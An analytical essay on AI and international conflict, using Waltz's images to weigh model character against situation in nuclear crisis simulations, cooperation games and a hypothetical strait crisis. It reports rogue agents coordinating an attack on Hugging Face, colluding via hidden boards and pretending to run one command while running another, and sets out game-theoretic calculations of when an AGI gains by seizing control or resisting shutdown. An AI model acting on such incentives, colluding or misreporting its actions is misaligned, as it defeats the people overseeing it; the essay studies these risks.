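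States are divided too, and scholars still use the model to explain their wars, but a government can usually stop its own army after signing a ceasefire. An agent in July could only post a request for the others to pause, with no way to enforce it. Agents are also easily misled about who speaks for the group. One that had concluded it should not harm outside systems carried on after another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. A human negotiator could perhaps exploit this weakness to stop an attack, but someone else could then restart it the same way.

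### Common purpose or shared training

Agents can behave alike without sharing a purpose. If a thousand copies of a model all cheat on a test, they may have learned the same bad habit, just as drivers across a country speed on empty roads without conspiring. The July evidence contains signs of this. Cotra reports that agents had set up another board, by a different method, five hours before the one that became popular. *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (SiliconANGLE, 2026) describes roughly 17,000 posts that earlier agents had left on a dormant German wiki, and *OpenAI's rogue AI agents used universities, wikis, and text-sharing sites* (Nolan, 2026) reports that researchers found at least 12 more websites. Agents may have told each other about some of these places, but OpenAI thinks the habit of making contact began in training where it had allowed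 agents to work together, and that they carried it over to tasks where it had not.

The most informative experiment would give the same agents the same tasks with no way to communicate. Any behavior they still shared would be due to their training and their situation. If some shared behavior disappeared, it would have depended on contact, but that alone would not prove a common purpose, since agents might use a message board only to copy useful tricks.

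Complementary behaviour would be better evidence. Copies with the same habits tend to do the same thing in the same situation, whereas members of a team do different things that fit together. Researchers could remove the agent doing a particular job and see whether another agent took over that job, even at some cost to its own task. They could also have the group decide against a member's plan and see whether that member complied.

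Agents from different developers would be a stronger test, because they have less training in common. GPT-5.6 Sol's part in the attack is weak evidence, since OpenAI trained both models. Another test is whether the group would stay together once its members' original reason for cooperating was gone. The July agents had mostly cooperated to beat a scorer, and OpenAI began shutting down the test runs on 19 July, so nobody knows whether they would have found a new goal.

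The sacrifices are the best evidence of common purpose so far, but they are ambiguous. A model that has learned to help its teammates may help anything that looks like a teammate, whatever the team's purpose. But a purpose can be shared even if training produced it. Armies drill recruits in the same habits so that they will fight as one, and this doesn't mean that they lack a common aim.

Agents' written accounts of their reasons are useful but not fully reliable. In more than 7 per cent of the transcripts the investigators studied, an agent pretended to run one command while running another. These were small and obvious trials, but a more careful group could leave a more misleading record. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR now wants independent investigators to have enough access to establish whether instances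 colluded and whether particular training runs encouraged the misconduct.

Two rival governments that relied on copies of one model would need to answer the same questions. If both copies held their fire in a simulated crisis while completely cut off from each other, they would probably just share a cautious disposition. If they held their fire only when they could exchange messages, each government would have to consider that its system might be cooperating with the enemy's, and that the two might later agree on something neither government wanted.

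## Does a model's character or its situation decide how it behaves?

Two governments that rely on copies of a cautious model can count on its caution only if the model stays cautious when circumstances change. If a model's character decides how it behaves, it should act in much the same way in different crises, and different models should act differently in the same crisis. If the situation decides, models should act alike in the same crisis and change their behavior when the crisis changes. Researchers have looked for both patterns in simulated crises.

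In early experiments, different models shared a tendency to escalate. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues had five models run invented nations that could trade, exchange messages, launch cyberattacks or use nuclear weapons. All five escalated, often through arms races and in rare cases to nuclear use. In the same year, Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national-security experts in a US-China crisis scenario. *AI Arms and Influence* recounts that the models were more aggressive than the experts and were strongly affected by how the scenario was framed. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes a 2025 study that found similar behaviour in 12 newer models.

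A shared tendency to escalate could come from similar training or from games that reward escalation. In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) had AI players lead two nuclear-armed nations through a border dispute and concluded that we don't know where AI escalation comes from.

### Payne's nuclear crises

Kenneth Payne, of the defence studies department at King's College London, ran the most detailed of these simulations for *AI Arms and Influence*. Three models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, played the leaders of two rival nuclear powers. One state had more warheads and the other a much larger army, an arrangement loosely based on the early Cold War. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, making 21 games and 329 turns in all.

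On every turn, each model assessed the situation and predicted its opponent's next move. It then announced a move publicly and chose its actual move privately, so it could bluff. Both sides moved at the same time, choosing from 30 options that ranged from complete surrender, through sanctions and conventional war, to a nuclear attack on cities. Each option had a score between −95 and 1,000, which the models could not see. All-out conventional war scored 100 and a tactical nuclear strike 450. The side that chose the higher-scoring option generally gained territory, and a large enough lead won the game. Nuclear moves carried a 5 to 15 per cent risk of an accident that made the action more extreme than the model had chosen, and only that model knew it was an accident.

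Nine games were open-ended, with a limit of 40 turns. The other 12 had a deadline of between 12 and 20 turns, when the side with more territory won.

| | Wins, open-ended | Wins, deadline | Average action score, open-ended | Average action score, deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 (100%) | 2 of 6 (33%) | 187 | 198 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 (0%) | 6 of 8 (75%) | 78 | 200 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 (25%) | 3 of 8 (38%) | 183 | 180 |

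The wins leave out games between two copies of the same model.

At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of the games. *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (King's College London, 2026) gives the same figure for threats and signals, and the paper itself gives it for both use and signalling. Full-scale nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it once, and GPT-5.2 twice chose a lesser step that an accident turned into total war. Opponents de-escalated after only a quarter of nuclear moves.

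No model chose any of the eight conciliatory options, which ranged from a symbolic concession to surrender. The mildest action any model took was to return to the starting line, which they chose 45 times, or about 7 per cent of the time. Accidents happened in 18 games, but no model told its opponent that an escalation had been unintended. The opponents tended to treat accidents as deliberate aggression, attributing chance events to the other side's character.

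Payne concludes that the characteristics of the actors "trump structural incentives". In a scenario about the loyalty of allies, Claude and Gemini were threatening each other's cities within 16 turns. Two copies of GPT-5.2 played the same scenario for 40 turns and never went beyond announcing that nuclear weapons were under consideration. Payne argues mainly against the view that material power decides outcomes, and his evidence on that point is good. GPT-5.2 had the stronger nuclear force in the open-ended games but lost every one it played against another model.

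### How far the evidence supports him

The effect of the deadline is the main difficulty for Payne's conclusion. Without a deadline, the models' average action scores differed by as much as 109 points, but with one they were within 20 points of each other. On this measure, changing the situation removed most of the difference between the models. Some differences remained. Claude never went beyond threatening cities, while Gemini chose to destroy them.

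Claude's results also show the influence of the situation. Its average score rose by only 11 points under deadlines, yet it went from winning every game to losing most of them, largely because GPT-5.2 had changed. A government that relied on Claude would therefore have done much worse even though its own model had hardly changed. In one game, Claude was close to total victory on turn 11 of 12, but it mistook GPT-5.2's earlier restraint for weakness. GPT-5.2 then threatened a strategic nuclear strike and won.

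Character still helps to explain why the deadline transformed GPT-5.2's behavior but had little effect on the other models. Payne suspects that OpenAI's training rewarded the model for avoiding harm, which made it slow to escalate but did not rule escalation out. Even when it used nuclear weapons, it described the strikes as limited to military targets.

It is also uncertain how much of the change the deadline itself caused. Payne did not run the same scenarios with and without a deadline, and the scenarios with deadlines had other alarming features. In one, the models learned that the side that struck first would probably survive. In another, defeat meant prison or execution for the leadership. Payne acknowledges that he cannot fully separate the deadline's effect from that of the rest of the scenario. However, GPT-5.2 had held back in earlier rounds of the first-strike scenario, when it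 had the same warning but no deadline was enforced, which suggests that the deadline mattered.

The most important structural condition was the same in all of Payne's games: two rivals, no third power and no authority that could enforce an agreement. The games can therefore show that different models behave differently under anarchy, but they cannot show how much anarchy contributes to that behavior.

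Anarchy may have contributed a good deal to the models' refusal to make concessions. All three models refused, so differences between them cannot explain it. The rules may explain it, because a side lost territory if it conceded while its opponent pressed on, and some scenarios warned that backing down would drive away allies. But all three models may also have learned from human writing that leaders should not back down.

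Some of the character the models showed also came from their instructions, which described one state's leader as unpredictable, with a decision style of "intuitive with bravado". Gemini, which Payne nicknames "The Madman", used those words about itself while playing that leader. Payne answers that each model played both leaders and kept its own style. That is reasonable, though it rests on few games.

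The small number of games limits every comparison. If GPT-5.2's 12 results were shuffled at random, all four open-ended games would be losses about 3 per cent of the time. The deadline effect is therefore unlikely to be pure luck, but finer comparisons are much less reliable. The games between copies are not a clean test of character, because each pair played a different scenario.

### Models, states and chance

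*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) describes a much larger experiment that varied both the model and the state it was advising. The researchers wrote 151 scenarios about nuclear policy, 76 of them about escalation, and gave each one to eight models. Within each scenario they changed only the name of the state facing the decision, and they asked every question five times.

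In the escalation scenarios, the share of answers that recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use ranged from 8 per cent for ERNIE to 23 per cent for GLM, both Chinese models. It varied more by state, from 10 per cent for the United States to 31 per cent for North Korea. The state seems to matter more than the model only if North Korea is included. The next highest state, Pakistan, was at 20 per cent, so without North Korea the range between states would be smaller than the range between models.

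A state's name is also an unusual kind of situation, because the facts of the crisis were the same and the differences in advice must have come from what the models had learned about each country. In a sample of the answers, a quarter of those advising China mentioned its policy of not using nuclear weapons first. An investigator could attribute such advice to the state's doctrine, which is a second-image cause, or to the model's beliefs about that doctrine, which is a first-image cause. If a model advised a strike because of outdated beliefs about North Korea, retraining it might help even if North Korea had not changed.

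Chance also played a large part. All five answers agreed on only 43 per cent of the escalation questions. The Chinese model DeepSeek made 78 per cent of its nuclear recommendations on questions to which it sometimes gave a non-nuclear answer. A government that consulted it once might be advised to make a nuclear threat and wrongly assume that the model would always give that advice. But a more consistent model is not necessarily more restrained. Gemini was the most consistent on escalation and also recommended nuclear use most often.

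GPT-5.2 took part in both this experiment and Payne's, so its behaviour in the two can be roughly compared. Jensen and colleagues found that every model recommended actual nuclear use in under 2 per cent of escalation answers. If a model used nuclear weapons 2 per cent of the time on each turn, and the turns were independent, it would use them at least once in about 20 per cent of 11-turn games. GPT-5.2 used them in all of Payne's deadline games, which lasted 11 turns on average. The same model behaved very differently when it had to win a long contest than when it had to answer a single question, although the two tests differed in too many ways to identify the cause.

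Even the language of the prompt can affect a model's behavior. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026), some models recommended a strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese than in English, although the strategic situation was the same. An English-language test may therefore show only part of a model's character.

### Repeated games

In simpler games, researchers can calculate what the situation rewards. *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (Payne and Alloui-Cros, 2025) uses the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. Each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, that player gets 5 and the other gets nothing. In a single round, defecting scores more whatever the other player does. Repetition can make cooperation worthwhile, because a player who defects now may lose points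 for it later.

Whether cooperation is worthwhile depends on the chance that the game ends after each round. Suppose the opponent cooperates until betrayed and then defects for the rest of the game. If the chance of ending is 10 per cent, the game lasts 10 rounds on average. Steady cooperation then earns 3 points a round, or 30 in total, while immediate betrayal earns 5 points in the first round and 1 in each of the other nine, or 14 in total. If the chance is 75 per cent, cooperation earns an average of 4 points and betrayal about 5.3. Against this opponent, cooperation scores higher only when the chance of ending is below 50 per cent.

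Payne and Alloui-Cros ran tournaments in which models from Google and OpenAI played against each other and against ten simple programmed strategies. As the chance of a match ending rose from 10 to 25 and then 75 per cent, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated 85, 77 and 2 per cent of the time, and OpenAI's GPT-4o mini 88, 87 and 96 per cent. Gemini did roughly what the situation rewarded, while GPT-4o mini became more cooperative just when the situation stopped rewarding cooperation.

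The tournaments had several phases, and strategies that scored well in one phase received more places in the next. When the chance of ending was 75 per cent, the OpenAI model was gone by the third phase, and Gemini grew from 2 of the 24 players to 16 by the fifth. Each model's character influenced how it played, but the situation determined which model survived. Nearly all the players in the final phase defected, so someone who saw only that phase might conclude that character had never mattered.

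These results come from one run of each tournament, with models that are now old. A developer's earlier model also seems a poor guide to its later ones. OpenAI's two models responded to time pressure in nearly opposite ways. GPT-4o mini hardly reacted to the prospect of an early end, except by cooperating more, whereas GPT-5.2 reacted to deadlines more strongly than either of its rivals. Both did tend towards restraint, however, and Payne sees striking parallels between the two generations.

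### The same models under different rules

Researchers can test the effect of anarchy by giving the same models a way to make binding agreements. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) did this in *CoopEval*, using six models and four games in which everyone gains from cooperation but each player is tempted to exploit the others. They told every model to maximise its own points. With nothing to help them cooperate, the newer models almost always defected, and the players achieved on average only 7 per cent of the possible gain from cooperation.

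Binding contracts raised this to 80 per cent. The models proposed contracts, voted on them, and then played a game in which the agreed payments were made automatically. In *CoopEval*'s version of the prisoner's dilemma, each player gets 2 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other player gets nothing. If both players agree beforehand that anyone who defects must pay the other 2 points, a player gets 2 by cooperating and 1 by defecting, whatever the other does. Cooperation is then in each player's own interest, so neither has to trust the other's character.

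Other arrangements helped less. A mediator that could make players' decisions for them achieved 70 per cent of the possible gain, and repeated play with the same partner achieved 59 per cent. When partners changed every round and players could see only each other's records, the figure fell to between 23 and 32 per cent. Changing the rules while keeping the models fixed made a large difference, which is strong evidence that failed cooperation has a third-image cause. But Tewolde and colleagues had told the models to be selfish, which left little room for character to affect the results, and no player risked destruction.

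Character had more influence in tests of the stag hunt, which Waltz used as a model of relations between states. GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 regularly failed to settle on hunting the stag, and contracts did not solve the problem for GPT-4o or the small Chinese model Qwen3-30B. Capable models tend to find the best move when a game has only one, but differences between them matter more when the best move depends on trust.

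Models also got very different results under the same contracts. GPT-4o received 45 per cent of what full cooperation would have given it, while one version of Gemini 3 Flash received 114 per cent because other players' payments added to its score. Claude Sonnet 4.5 received 56 per cent, partly because it was sometimes too generous. Enforcement made most players better off, but their characters still affected how they divided the gains.

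Two experiments with simulated towns come close to testing character and enforcement together. In the first, the company Emergence AI kept the town the same, with laws but no enforcement, and changed the model that ran the agents. *Guardrails Between Agents* (Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin, 2026) reports that all ten agents died within four days in the town that ran on xAI's Grok. All ten survived in the Gemini town despite extreme violence, and all ten died in the GPT-5-mini town although there was little violence. In the second experiment, Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin rebuilt the town, used only Grok, and changed the enforcement.

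When the software blocked criminal actions before they took effect, there were no crimes, but the agents still made 341 attempts in 18 runs. Punishment after the fact did little to change the offenders' behaviour. In one set of runs, a single agent committed at least 86 per cent of the crimes and usually offended again within about an hour of game time after being punished. That agent used the same model as its neighbours, but its instructions had encouraged it to offend. A model's training is thus only part of what makes an agent behave as it does.

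The researchers also tested an enforcer that was not neutral. They divided the agents among three organisations and let one of them run the system. When that organisation cheated, the system let through 71 crimes by the organisation's own agents, rejected all 42 complaints against them and upheld all 55 of the organisation's false accusations against others. A shared record that each organisation could check for itself prevented both the crimes and the false convictions. Two of the researchers designed the record system, though they registered their plans in advance. The agents also had no way to attack it. The result fits Waltz's doubts about world government, because an authority strong enough to keep the peace can also favour one side.

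### An experiment that would separate the two causes

A decisive test would put every model into every situation. The simplest version has two models and two sets of rules, one with no authority and one with an authority that enforces agreements. Suppose it produced these invented results for the share of crises that end in war:

| | No authority | Authority enforces agreements |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 20% | 5% |
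| Model B | 60% | 10% |

Replacing model B with model A would prevent 40 wars in every 100 crises under anarchy, but only 5 under an authority. Creating the authority would prevent 50 wars in every 100 crises if states used model B, but 15 if they used model A. With results like these, no single figure could show whether character or structure matters more, because the effect of each depends on the other. The results would still support Waltz's distinction. Model B's character would make war more likely in a given crisis, while anarchy would make war more likely with either model.

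If the models behaved differently from one another but each behaved much the same under both sets of rules, the evidence would favour the first image. It would favour the third if the models behaved alike and changed their behaviour when the rules changed. The answer would also depend on which models and rules the researchers chose. Testing three similar models would make character look unimportant, just as using a single set of rules made the effect of structure hard to see in Payne's tournament. Researchers should therefore use models that armies might buy and institutions that states might accept, including an authority that one state controls.

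A full test would vary more than enforcement. It would run each scenario with and without a deadline, and with both two and five great powers, because Waltz expected overreaction between two powers and miscalculation among several. None of the experiments described here changed the number of great powers in a crisis, and Payne lists crises with more than two sides as future work. The test should also vary the instructions separately from the model, so that behavior produced by an assigned "madman" role is not mistaken for the model's own character. Some scenarios should reward concessions, because otherwise a refusal to concede would reveal little about the model's character.

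Each model should also play against fixed, programmed opponents before it plays against other models. Claude's losing record under deadlines came mostly from a change in its opponent, and researchers can tell whether a model's own conduct has changed only if its opponent stays the same. The games between models would then show how their characters combine, which matters because war involves at least two sides.

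The rules that turn moves into results need the same care. Matlin (2026) warns in *Position* that a language model acting as referee can cause escalation by how it describes events. Payne avoided this by calculating territory and losses with fixed formulas. A test that used a model as referee would need to try several models in that role, or the effect of the referee's character could be mistaken for an effect of the situation.

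The test would also need far more than 21 games. Detecting a difference between war in 20 per cent and 30 per cent of crises, by the usual statistical standards, would take about 290 games under each condition. Testing four models with two levels of enforcement, two different numbers of powers, and games with and without deadlines would create 32 conditions and require more than 9,000 games. That is a large number, but Jensen and colleagues collected about 380,000 answers.

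In nearly all crisis simulations so far, the model has either led a state or advised one. That setup assumes the AI is an individual decision-maker or part of a government, so it cannot show how an AI would behave if it had its own money and computers to protect. Researchers could test this by running the same crisis with the model as a leader, as an adviser whom a human may overrule, and as a party acting for itself.

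## What each placement predicts

An invented crisis can show where the five placements of AI lead to different forecasts. Arvia and Belmar are nuclear-armed states that claim the same strait. Each government relies on an AI adviser to interpret radar and satellite data, and both advisers run on a model supplied by Corex, a firm in a third country. An AI agent that no one controls owns a data centre on Belmar's coast. It kept running after the trading company that built it closed, and it pays for its own computing in a dozen countries. Arvia's parliament is about to vote on seizing the assets of such agents.

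One night, Arvia's main early-warning radar loses power. Arvia's adviser reports that an attack has probably begun, and the president puts the missile crews on alert. Belmar's adviser detects the alert and reports that Arvia is probably about to strike. An hour earlier, the agent moved most of its money out of Arvia. Each president has ten minutes to decide whether to fire.

| Where AI belongs | Parties | Trigger | Signs to watch | Remedy | Evidence against |
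|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individual decision-maker | The presidents and the Corex model | The model is too ready to read a silent radar as an attack | False alarms in simulated outages | Retrain or replace the model | Other models give the same warning |
| Part of states and firms | Arvia, Belmar and Corex | Officials pass on the warning unchecked | Shorter reviews, and several reports that rest on one output | Independent checks and a second supplier | Careful and careless ministries act alike |
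| Independent power | Arvia, Belmar and the agent | The agent cuts the power to stop Arvia from seizing its assets | The agent buys protection and spare computers | Enforceable property rights, or a bargain with the agent | A court order is enough to stop the agent |
| Feature of the system | Arvia and Belmar | Each fears losing its missiles if it waits | AI makes hidden missiles easier to find | Missiles that can survive an attack, and limits both sides can check | Crises are just as dangerous when the missiles are safe |
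| Fourth image | Networks of people and machines that cross borders | A cause that lies outside the other three images | Crises that match in every known respect but end differently | None until someone identifies the cause | One of the three images explains the difference |

The record of one night fits nearly all of these views, so it cannot show which is right. But they predict different results if conditions change. Investigators could feed the same radar data to another firm's model. If it reported a power cut and advised waiting, the Corex model's disposition would look like a cause. They could also give Arvia's officials an hour instead of ten minutes and see whether anyone questioned the warning. If an engineer traced the outage to a worn-out transformer, that would rule out the agent as its cause. The other explanations would still be possible, because an outage from any cause could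 have produced the false alarm.

The shared supplier also gives each side an unusual source of intelligence about the other. Arvia could enter Belmar's situation into its own copy of the model and read the advice it produces. Advice to wait would make it safer for Arvia to wait too, while advice to fire would give Arvia a reason to fire first.

### One shared model or ten separate ones

Where a forecaster places AI affects how she adds up the risks. Suppose ten developers each run an independent 2 per cent risk of causing a disaster this year. The chance that none of them causes one is 0.98¹⁰, or 81.7 per cent, so the risk of at least one disaster is 18.3 per cent. Making one developer perfectly safe lowers it to 16.6 per cent. This risk is structural by the one-agent test, because changing one developer barely reduces it.

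If all ten developers instead depend on one shared model with a 2 per cent chance of failing each year, the chance of any disaster is 2 per cent a year, and correcting that model removes it. But a failure would strike all ten at once. Sharing a model therefore makes failures rarer but larger, and the expected number of disasters is 0.2 a year in both cases.

Whether that is an improvement depends on how much damage people could recover from. If a single disaster would be irreversible, sharing is safer, since it cuts the risk from 18.3 to 2 per cent. If people could recover from one disaster but not from ten together, sharing is more dangerous. With ten separate models, the chance of even two disasters in the same year is only 1.6 per cent, and ten are practically impossible.

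Arvia and Belmar face the same choice on a smaller scale. Suppose each government's AI adviser has a 2 per cent chance of giving a false alarm during a crisis. If the advisers use unrelated models, the chance that at least one gives a false alarm is about 4 per cent, but the chance that both do is only 0.04 per cent. If they share a flaw that always affects both at once, both chances become 2 per cent. When only one government is frightened, there may still be time to discover the mistake. If war requires both to be frightened, the shared supplier makes war fifty times more likely.

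This arithmetic does not explain why each developer runs a 2 per cent risk. If the ten developers are careless for unrelated reasons, each needs its own correction, but if competition keeps them all from spending more on safety, one rule that binds them all could make each of them safer. A rule that halved every developer's risk would reduce the total to 9.6 per cent, about as much as making five of the ten perfectly safe.

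A shared model might also help rivals cooperate. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), which tests AI models on safety problems set up as games, includes a scenario in which a defence minister must decide what to do about autonomous strike drones. His country and its rival would both do fairly well under a limit both could verify, but either would gain a decisive edge by accelerating while the other held back. Grok 4.1 Fast advised the minister to accelerate, and Claude Opus 4.5 advised him to accept the limit.

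If Arvia and Belmar both followed Claude's advice, they would get the limit. If both followed Grok's, they would get an arms race, and if they used different models, the more cautious state would fall behind. Neither state has to keep a shared cautious supplier or take its advice, even though sharing one looks attractive. Once Belmar knows that Arvia's adviser favours restraint, it can gain by switching to a more aggressive model. The supplier's character affects the advice, but the states may not be able to follow it safely because nobody can hold them both to the limit.

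### Counting rivals

The placements also imply different numbers of rival pairs. If AI is only a tool or a feature of the system, Arvia and Belmar are the only powers, so there is one pair. If the agent counts as a power too, there are three pairs. If Corex becomes powerful enough to count as a fourth, there are six. In general, *n* powers form *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs. If each pair had an independent 2 per cent chance of going to war in a given year, the chance of at least one war that year would be 2 per cent with two powers, 5.9 per cent with three and 11.4 per cent with four.

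Waltz also thought that two-power systems were more stable, mainly because "who is a danger to whom is never in doubt" and neither power can leave anyone else to deal with the threat. He did not argue from the number of pairs. With several great powers, each may hope that another will respond, and an ambitious state may gamble that its opponents will not unite. Waltz observes that Neville Chamberlain could treat Czechoslovakia as a faraway country in 1938, but Harry Truman could not treat Korea that way in 1950.

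The crisis in the strait exposes a weakness in this argument. If Arvia believes that only Belmar could have cut off its radar, it will blame Belmar at once. That certainty helps if Belmar is responsible, but if the agent did it, Arvia could start a war with the wrong opponent. A world with three powers might be more dangerous if leaders believe there are only two.

An experiment with language models gives some evidence that adding a third player makes war more likely. In *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs*, Chupilkin (2026) had AI players choose each round between attacking and doing nothing. The game ended after any attack or after ten rounds. A player did best by attacking peaceful rivals, second best if everyone stayed peaceful, worse in a mutual attack, and worst by doing nothing while a rival attacked. War broke out in 65 per cent of the two-player games and 81.3 per cent of the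 three-player games.

The results for Anthropic's Sonnet are the most informative, because the other three models already fought in 52 of their 60 two-player games and could not fight much more often. Sonnet fought in none of its 20 two-player games but in six of its 20 three-player games. If a single pair of Sonnet players carries no risk of war, the larger number of pairs cannot explain this change, but a small risk might have gone unnoticed. If each pair had an 11 per cent chance of war, three pairs would produce war about 30 per cent of the time, and there would be roughly a 10 per cent chance of seeing no war in 20 two-player games.

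Across all four models, the share of the players' written reasoning that concerned caution or striking first rose from 28 to 34 per cent when Chupilkin added the third player. An extra rival may therefore have made existing relationships more tense as well as adding new ones. But the experiment leaves out much of what Waltz thought made a world of several powers dangerous, because the players were equally strong, could not form alliances and, in the three-player games, could not exchange messages.

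The main objection to counting pairs is that it ignores unequal strength. Arvia and Belmar could destroy each other's cities, and they are perhaps the only one of the six pairs that could fight a nuclear war. The agent has money and a data centre, and Corex could withdraw its model but could not invade anyone. A dispute between Belmar and the agent might end with the police switching off the data centre. Giving both pairs a 2 per cent risk of "war" would treat very different events as equal.

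Weak actors can matter if they draw strong ones into a fight. Serbia was not a great power in 1914, but its quarrel with Austria-Hungary involved states that were. Similarly, the agent might be too weak to threaten Arvia but still able to cause a war between Arvia and Belmar.

The count also assumes that each pair is equally hostile however many powers there are. Two great powers may concentrate all their fears on each other, which is why Waltz expected them to overreact. If the only pair in a two-power world had a 12 per cent annual risk of war, that world would be slightly more dangerous than a four-power world in which each of the six pairs had a 2 per cent risk. Extra powers may also restrain one another, since a state that attacks one rival leaves itself exposed to the rest. The count shows that new actors create new relationships, but whether they make war more likely depends on how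 dangerous each relationship is.

### Salib and Goldstein's game

*AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) offers a simple mathematical model of AI as an independent power. The model is a game in which humanity and AI systems have conflicting goals and roughly comparable power. Each side can either leave the other alone or attack, which means trying to disempower the other permanently. For humans, switching off or retraining the AI counts as an attack.

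| | AI attacks | AI leaves humanity alone |
|---|---|---|
| Humanity attacks | 1,000 each | Humanity 5,000, AI 0 |
| Humanity leaves AI alone | Humanity 0, AI 5,000 | 3,000 each |

This is a prisoner's dilemma, so both sides attack and receive 1,000 each, although each would receive 3,000 if neither attacked. Only the order of the payoffs matters, not their exact values. Salib and Goldstein assume that striking first gives a large advantage, and they accept that other assumptions would produce a different game.

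They trace the problem partly to the law. An AI system is currently property, and a company that owns one has a strong reason to replace it if its goals differ from the company's. Threatening the AI with punishment would not help, because it already expects to lose everything. A legal right not to be switched off would be unreliable, since people could withdraw it as AI became more capable, and it would benefit the AI mainly at its owner's expense.

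Salib and Goldstein therefore propose giving such systems the right to make contracts, own property and sue for damages. A contract in which each side promised not to destroy the other would be useless, because after a breach nobody would be left to sue. Ordinary trade might work better. For example, people could supply computing power in return for a new medicine, and each honest exchange would make continued peace more valuable.

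In their simplified example, a side that destroys a peaceful opponent gains 10 points. If both attack, each gets 2, and a side that keeps the peace while the other attacks gets nothing. Each round of honest trade gives both sides 4 points, so a successful attack is worth more than two rounds of trade but less than three. If the choice is between attacking at once and trading for three rounds, the game is a stag hunt, in which each side does best by keeping the peace if the other does too. Peace is then the better choice for a side that thinks the other is more than 50 per cent likely to keep it. With ten rounds of trade ahead, about 6 per cent would be enough.

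### More players

Salib and Goldstein treat all AI systems as one player. They argue that copies with identical goals would act as a single decision-maker if they could coordinate, and that the first artificial general intelligence (AGI) might discourage investment in others. But when AI agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, copies of the same model disagreed and got in each other's way, which is a reason to doubt that AI systems would act as one player. Treating humanity as one player is even less convincing, because Arvia and Belmar have no common government. A contract enforced by Arvia's courts would not stop Belmar from switching the agent off.

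In the three-round game, dividing humanity into more states makes peace harder to reach, even though the gains from trade are the same. Suppose the AI must trust Arvia and Belmar separately, and an attack by either would leave it with nothing. Peace is still its better choice only if the chance that neither attacks is above 50 per cent. If the two states decide independently, the AI must think each is more than 71 per cent likely to keep the peace. With five states, it would need about 87 per cent for each.

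It also matters which humans the AI faces. An agent that runs entirely on one firm's computers would gain little by destroying that firm. If attacking a peaceful host in the original game were worth 2,000 to the agent instead of 5,000, the agent would do better to leave the host alone and receive 3,000. But as the agent found other places to run, the value of an attack would rise, and once it passed 3,000 the agent would again do better to attack. A firm might therefore run an agent safely for years and wrongly conclude that the agent's character was the reason.

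*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root 2026) uses the prisoner's dilemma with different players, the United States and China, which compete for AGI. Economic growth is highest if they cooperate, but in the basic version of the game each does better by sabotaging the other. In this model, the danger comes before any AI is powerful enough to be a player. Salib and Goldstein similarly point out that two hostile groups of people would still be in conflict even if each had an AI that served it perfectly.

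*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) reaches a more hopeful conclusion about two states racing to build superintelligence, describing conditions in which both would choose a moratorium out of self-interest. Its model has only two players, but earlier research on AI races suggests that adding more would make those conditions rarer. If that is right, a moratorium that the two leading states could sustain might fail once a third state joined the race.

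Saklakov (2026), in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, asks when a single AGI would gain by seizing control. The AGI earns a fixed reward in each period but loses all future rewards if humans shut it down. A takeover removes that risk but imposes a one-time loss. If the AGI discounts each later period by 1 per cent and faces a 1 per cent chance of shutdown per period, it expects about 50 periods' worth of reward from cooperating and 99, minus the one-time loss, from a takeover. It therefore gains by seizing control if that loss is less than about 49 periods' reward.

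Under the same formula, if Arvia and Belmar each had an independent 1 per cent chance of shutting the AGI down, cooperating would be worth only about 34 periods' reward, and a takeover would be worthwhile at any cost below about 65. Defeating two states would presumably cost more than defeating one, so the overall effect of adding a second state is uncertain. If the combined chance of a shutdown instead fell to 0.1 per cent, a takeover would be worthwhile only at a cost below about eight. Saklakov assumes that a takeover always succeeds, so these figures probably overstate the AGI's incentive to attempt one.

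Saklakov proves that peace between humans and this AGI is unstable if the AGI would lose nothing by fighting. He only conjectures that, among several AGIs, one such system would be enough to cause conflict. If so, safety would depend on the system least inclined to peace. If each of ten AGIs independently had a 90 per cent chance of preferring peace, the chance that all ten did would be only 35 per cent. The conjecture may be too pessimistic, because nine peaceful systems might help people to stop the tenth, but they might also join it. Saklakov considers both possibilities.

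None of these models covers a game with two rival states, a firm and an independent agent. The most important difference in such a game would probably be that the players could form alliances. Saklakov suggests that human factions might bid for an AGI's support. Arvia could drop its plan to seize the agent's assets and offer it protection in return for help against Belmar. War between humanity and AI would become less likely because the agent would have human allies, but war between Arvia and Belmar might become more likely, since Arvia would be stronger and Belmar would have a reason to attack before the alliance took effect.

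### The cost of a wrong placement

The most harmful mistake in the strait would be to treat the agent as a tool of Belmar. Suppose retaliating against an innocent Belmar would do 100 units of harm, and failing to answer a real attack by Belmar would do 20. Arvia should then retaliate only if it is more than 83 per cent sure that Belmar is responsible. If its analysts put the probability at 70 per cent and think the agent may be to blame, they should advise waiting. If they believe AI can only be someone's tool, they may raise that 70 per cent to nearly 100 and advise retaliating.

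The opposite mistake would help a guilty government. If Belmar did cut off the radar but Arvia blamed a rogue agent, Belmar would learn that it could attack through machines and deny responsibility. That would weaken deterrence, which depends on a state expecting punishment for its own acts. Governments would also have less reason to supervise their systems if they could disown whatever went wrong.

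Treating a weak agent as a power could help to make it one, and Goldstein's idea of giving AI systems territory carries the same risk. But if the agent were already powerful, a routine police raid on its data centre could start a war. Salib and Goldstein suggest attaching duties to an AI's legal rights, such as a ban on improving its own abilities without human oversight. This might limit the harm from recognising an agent too early, but only while somebody can still enforce the duties.

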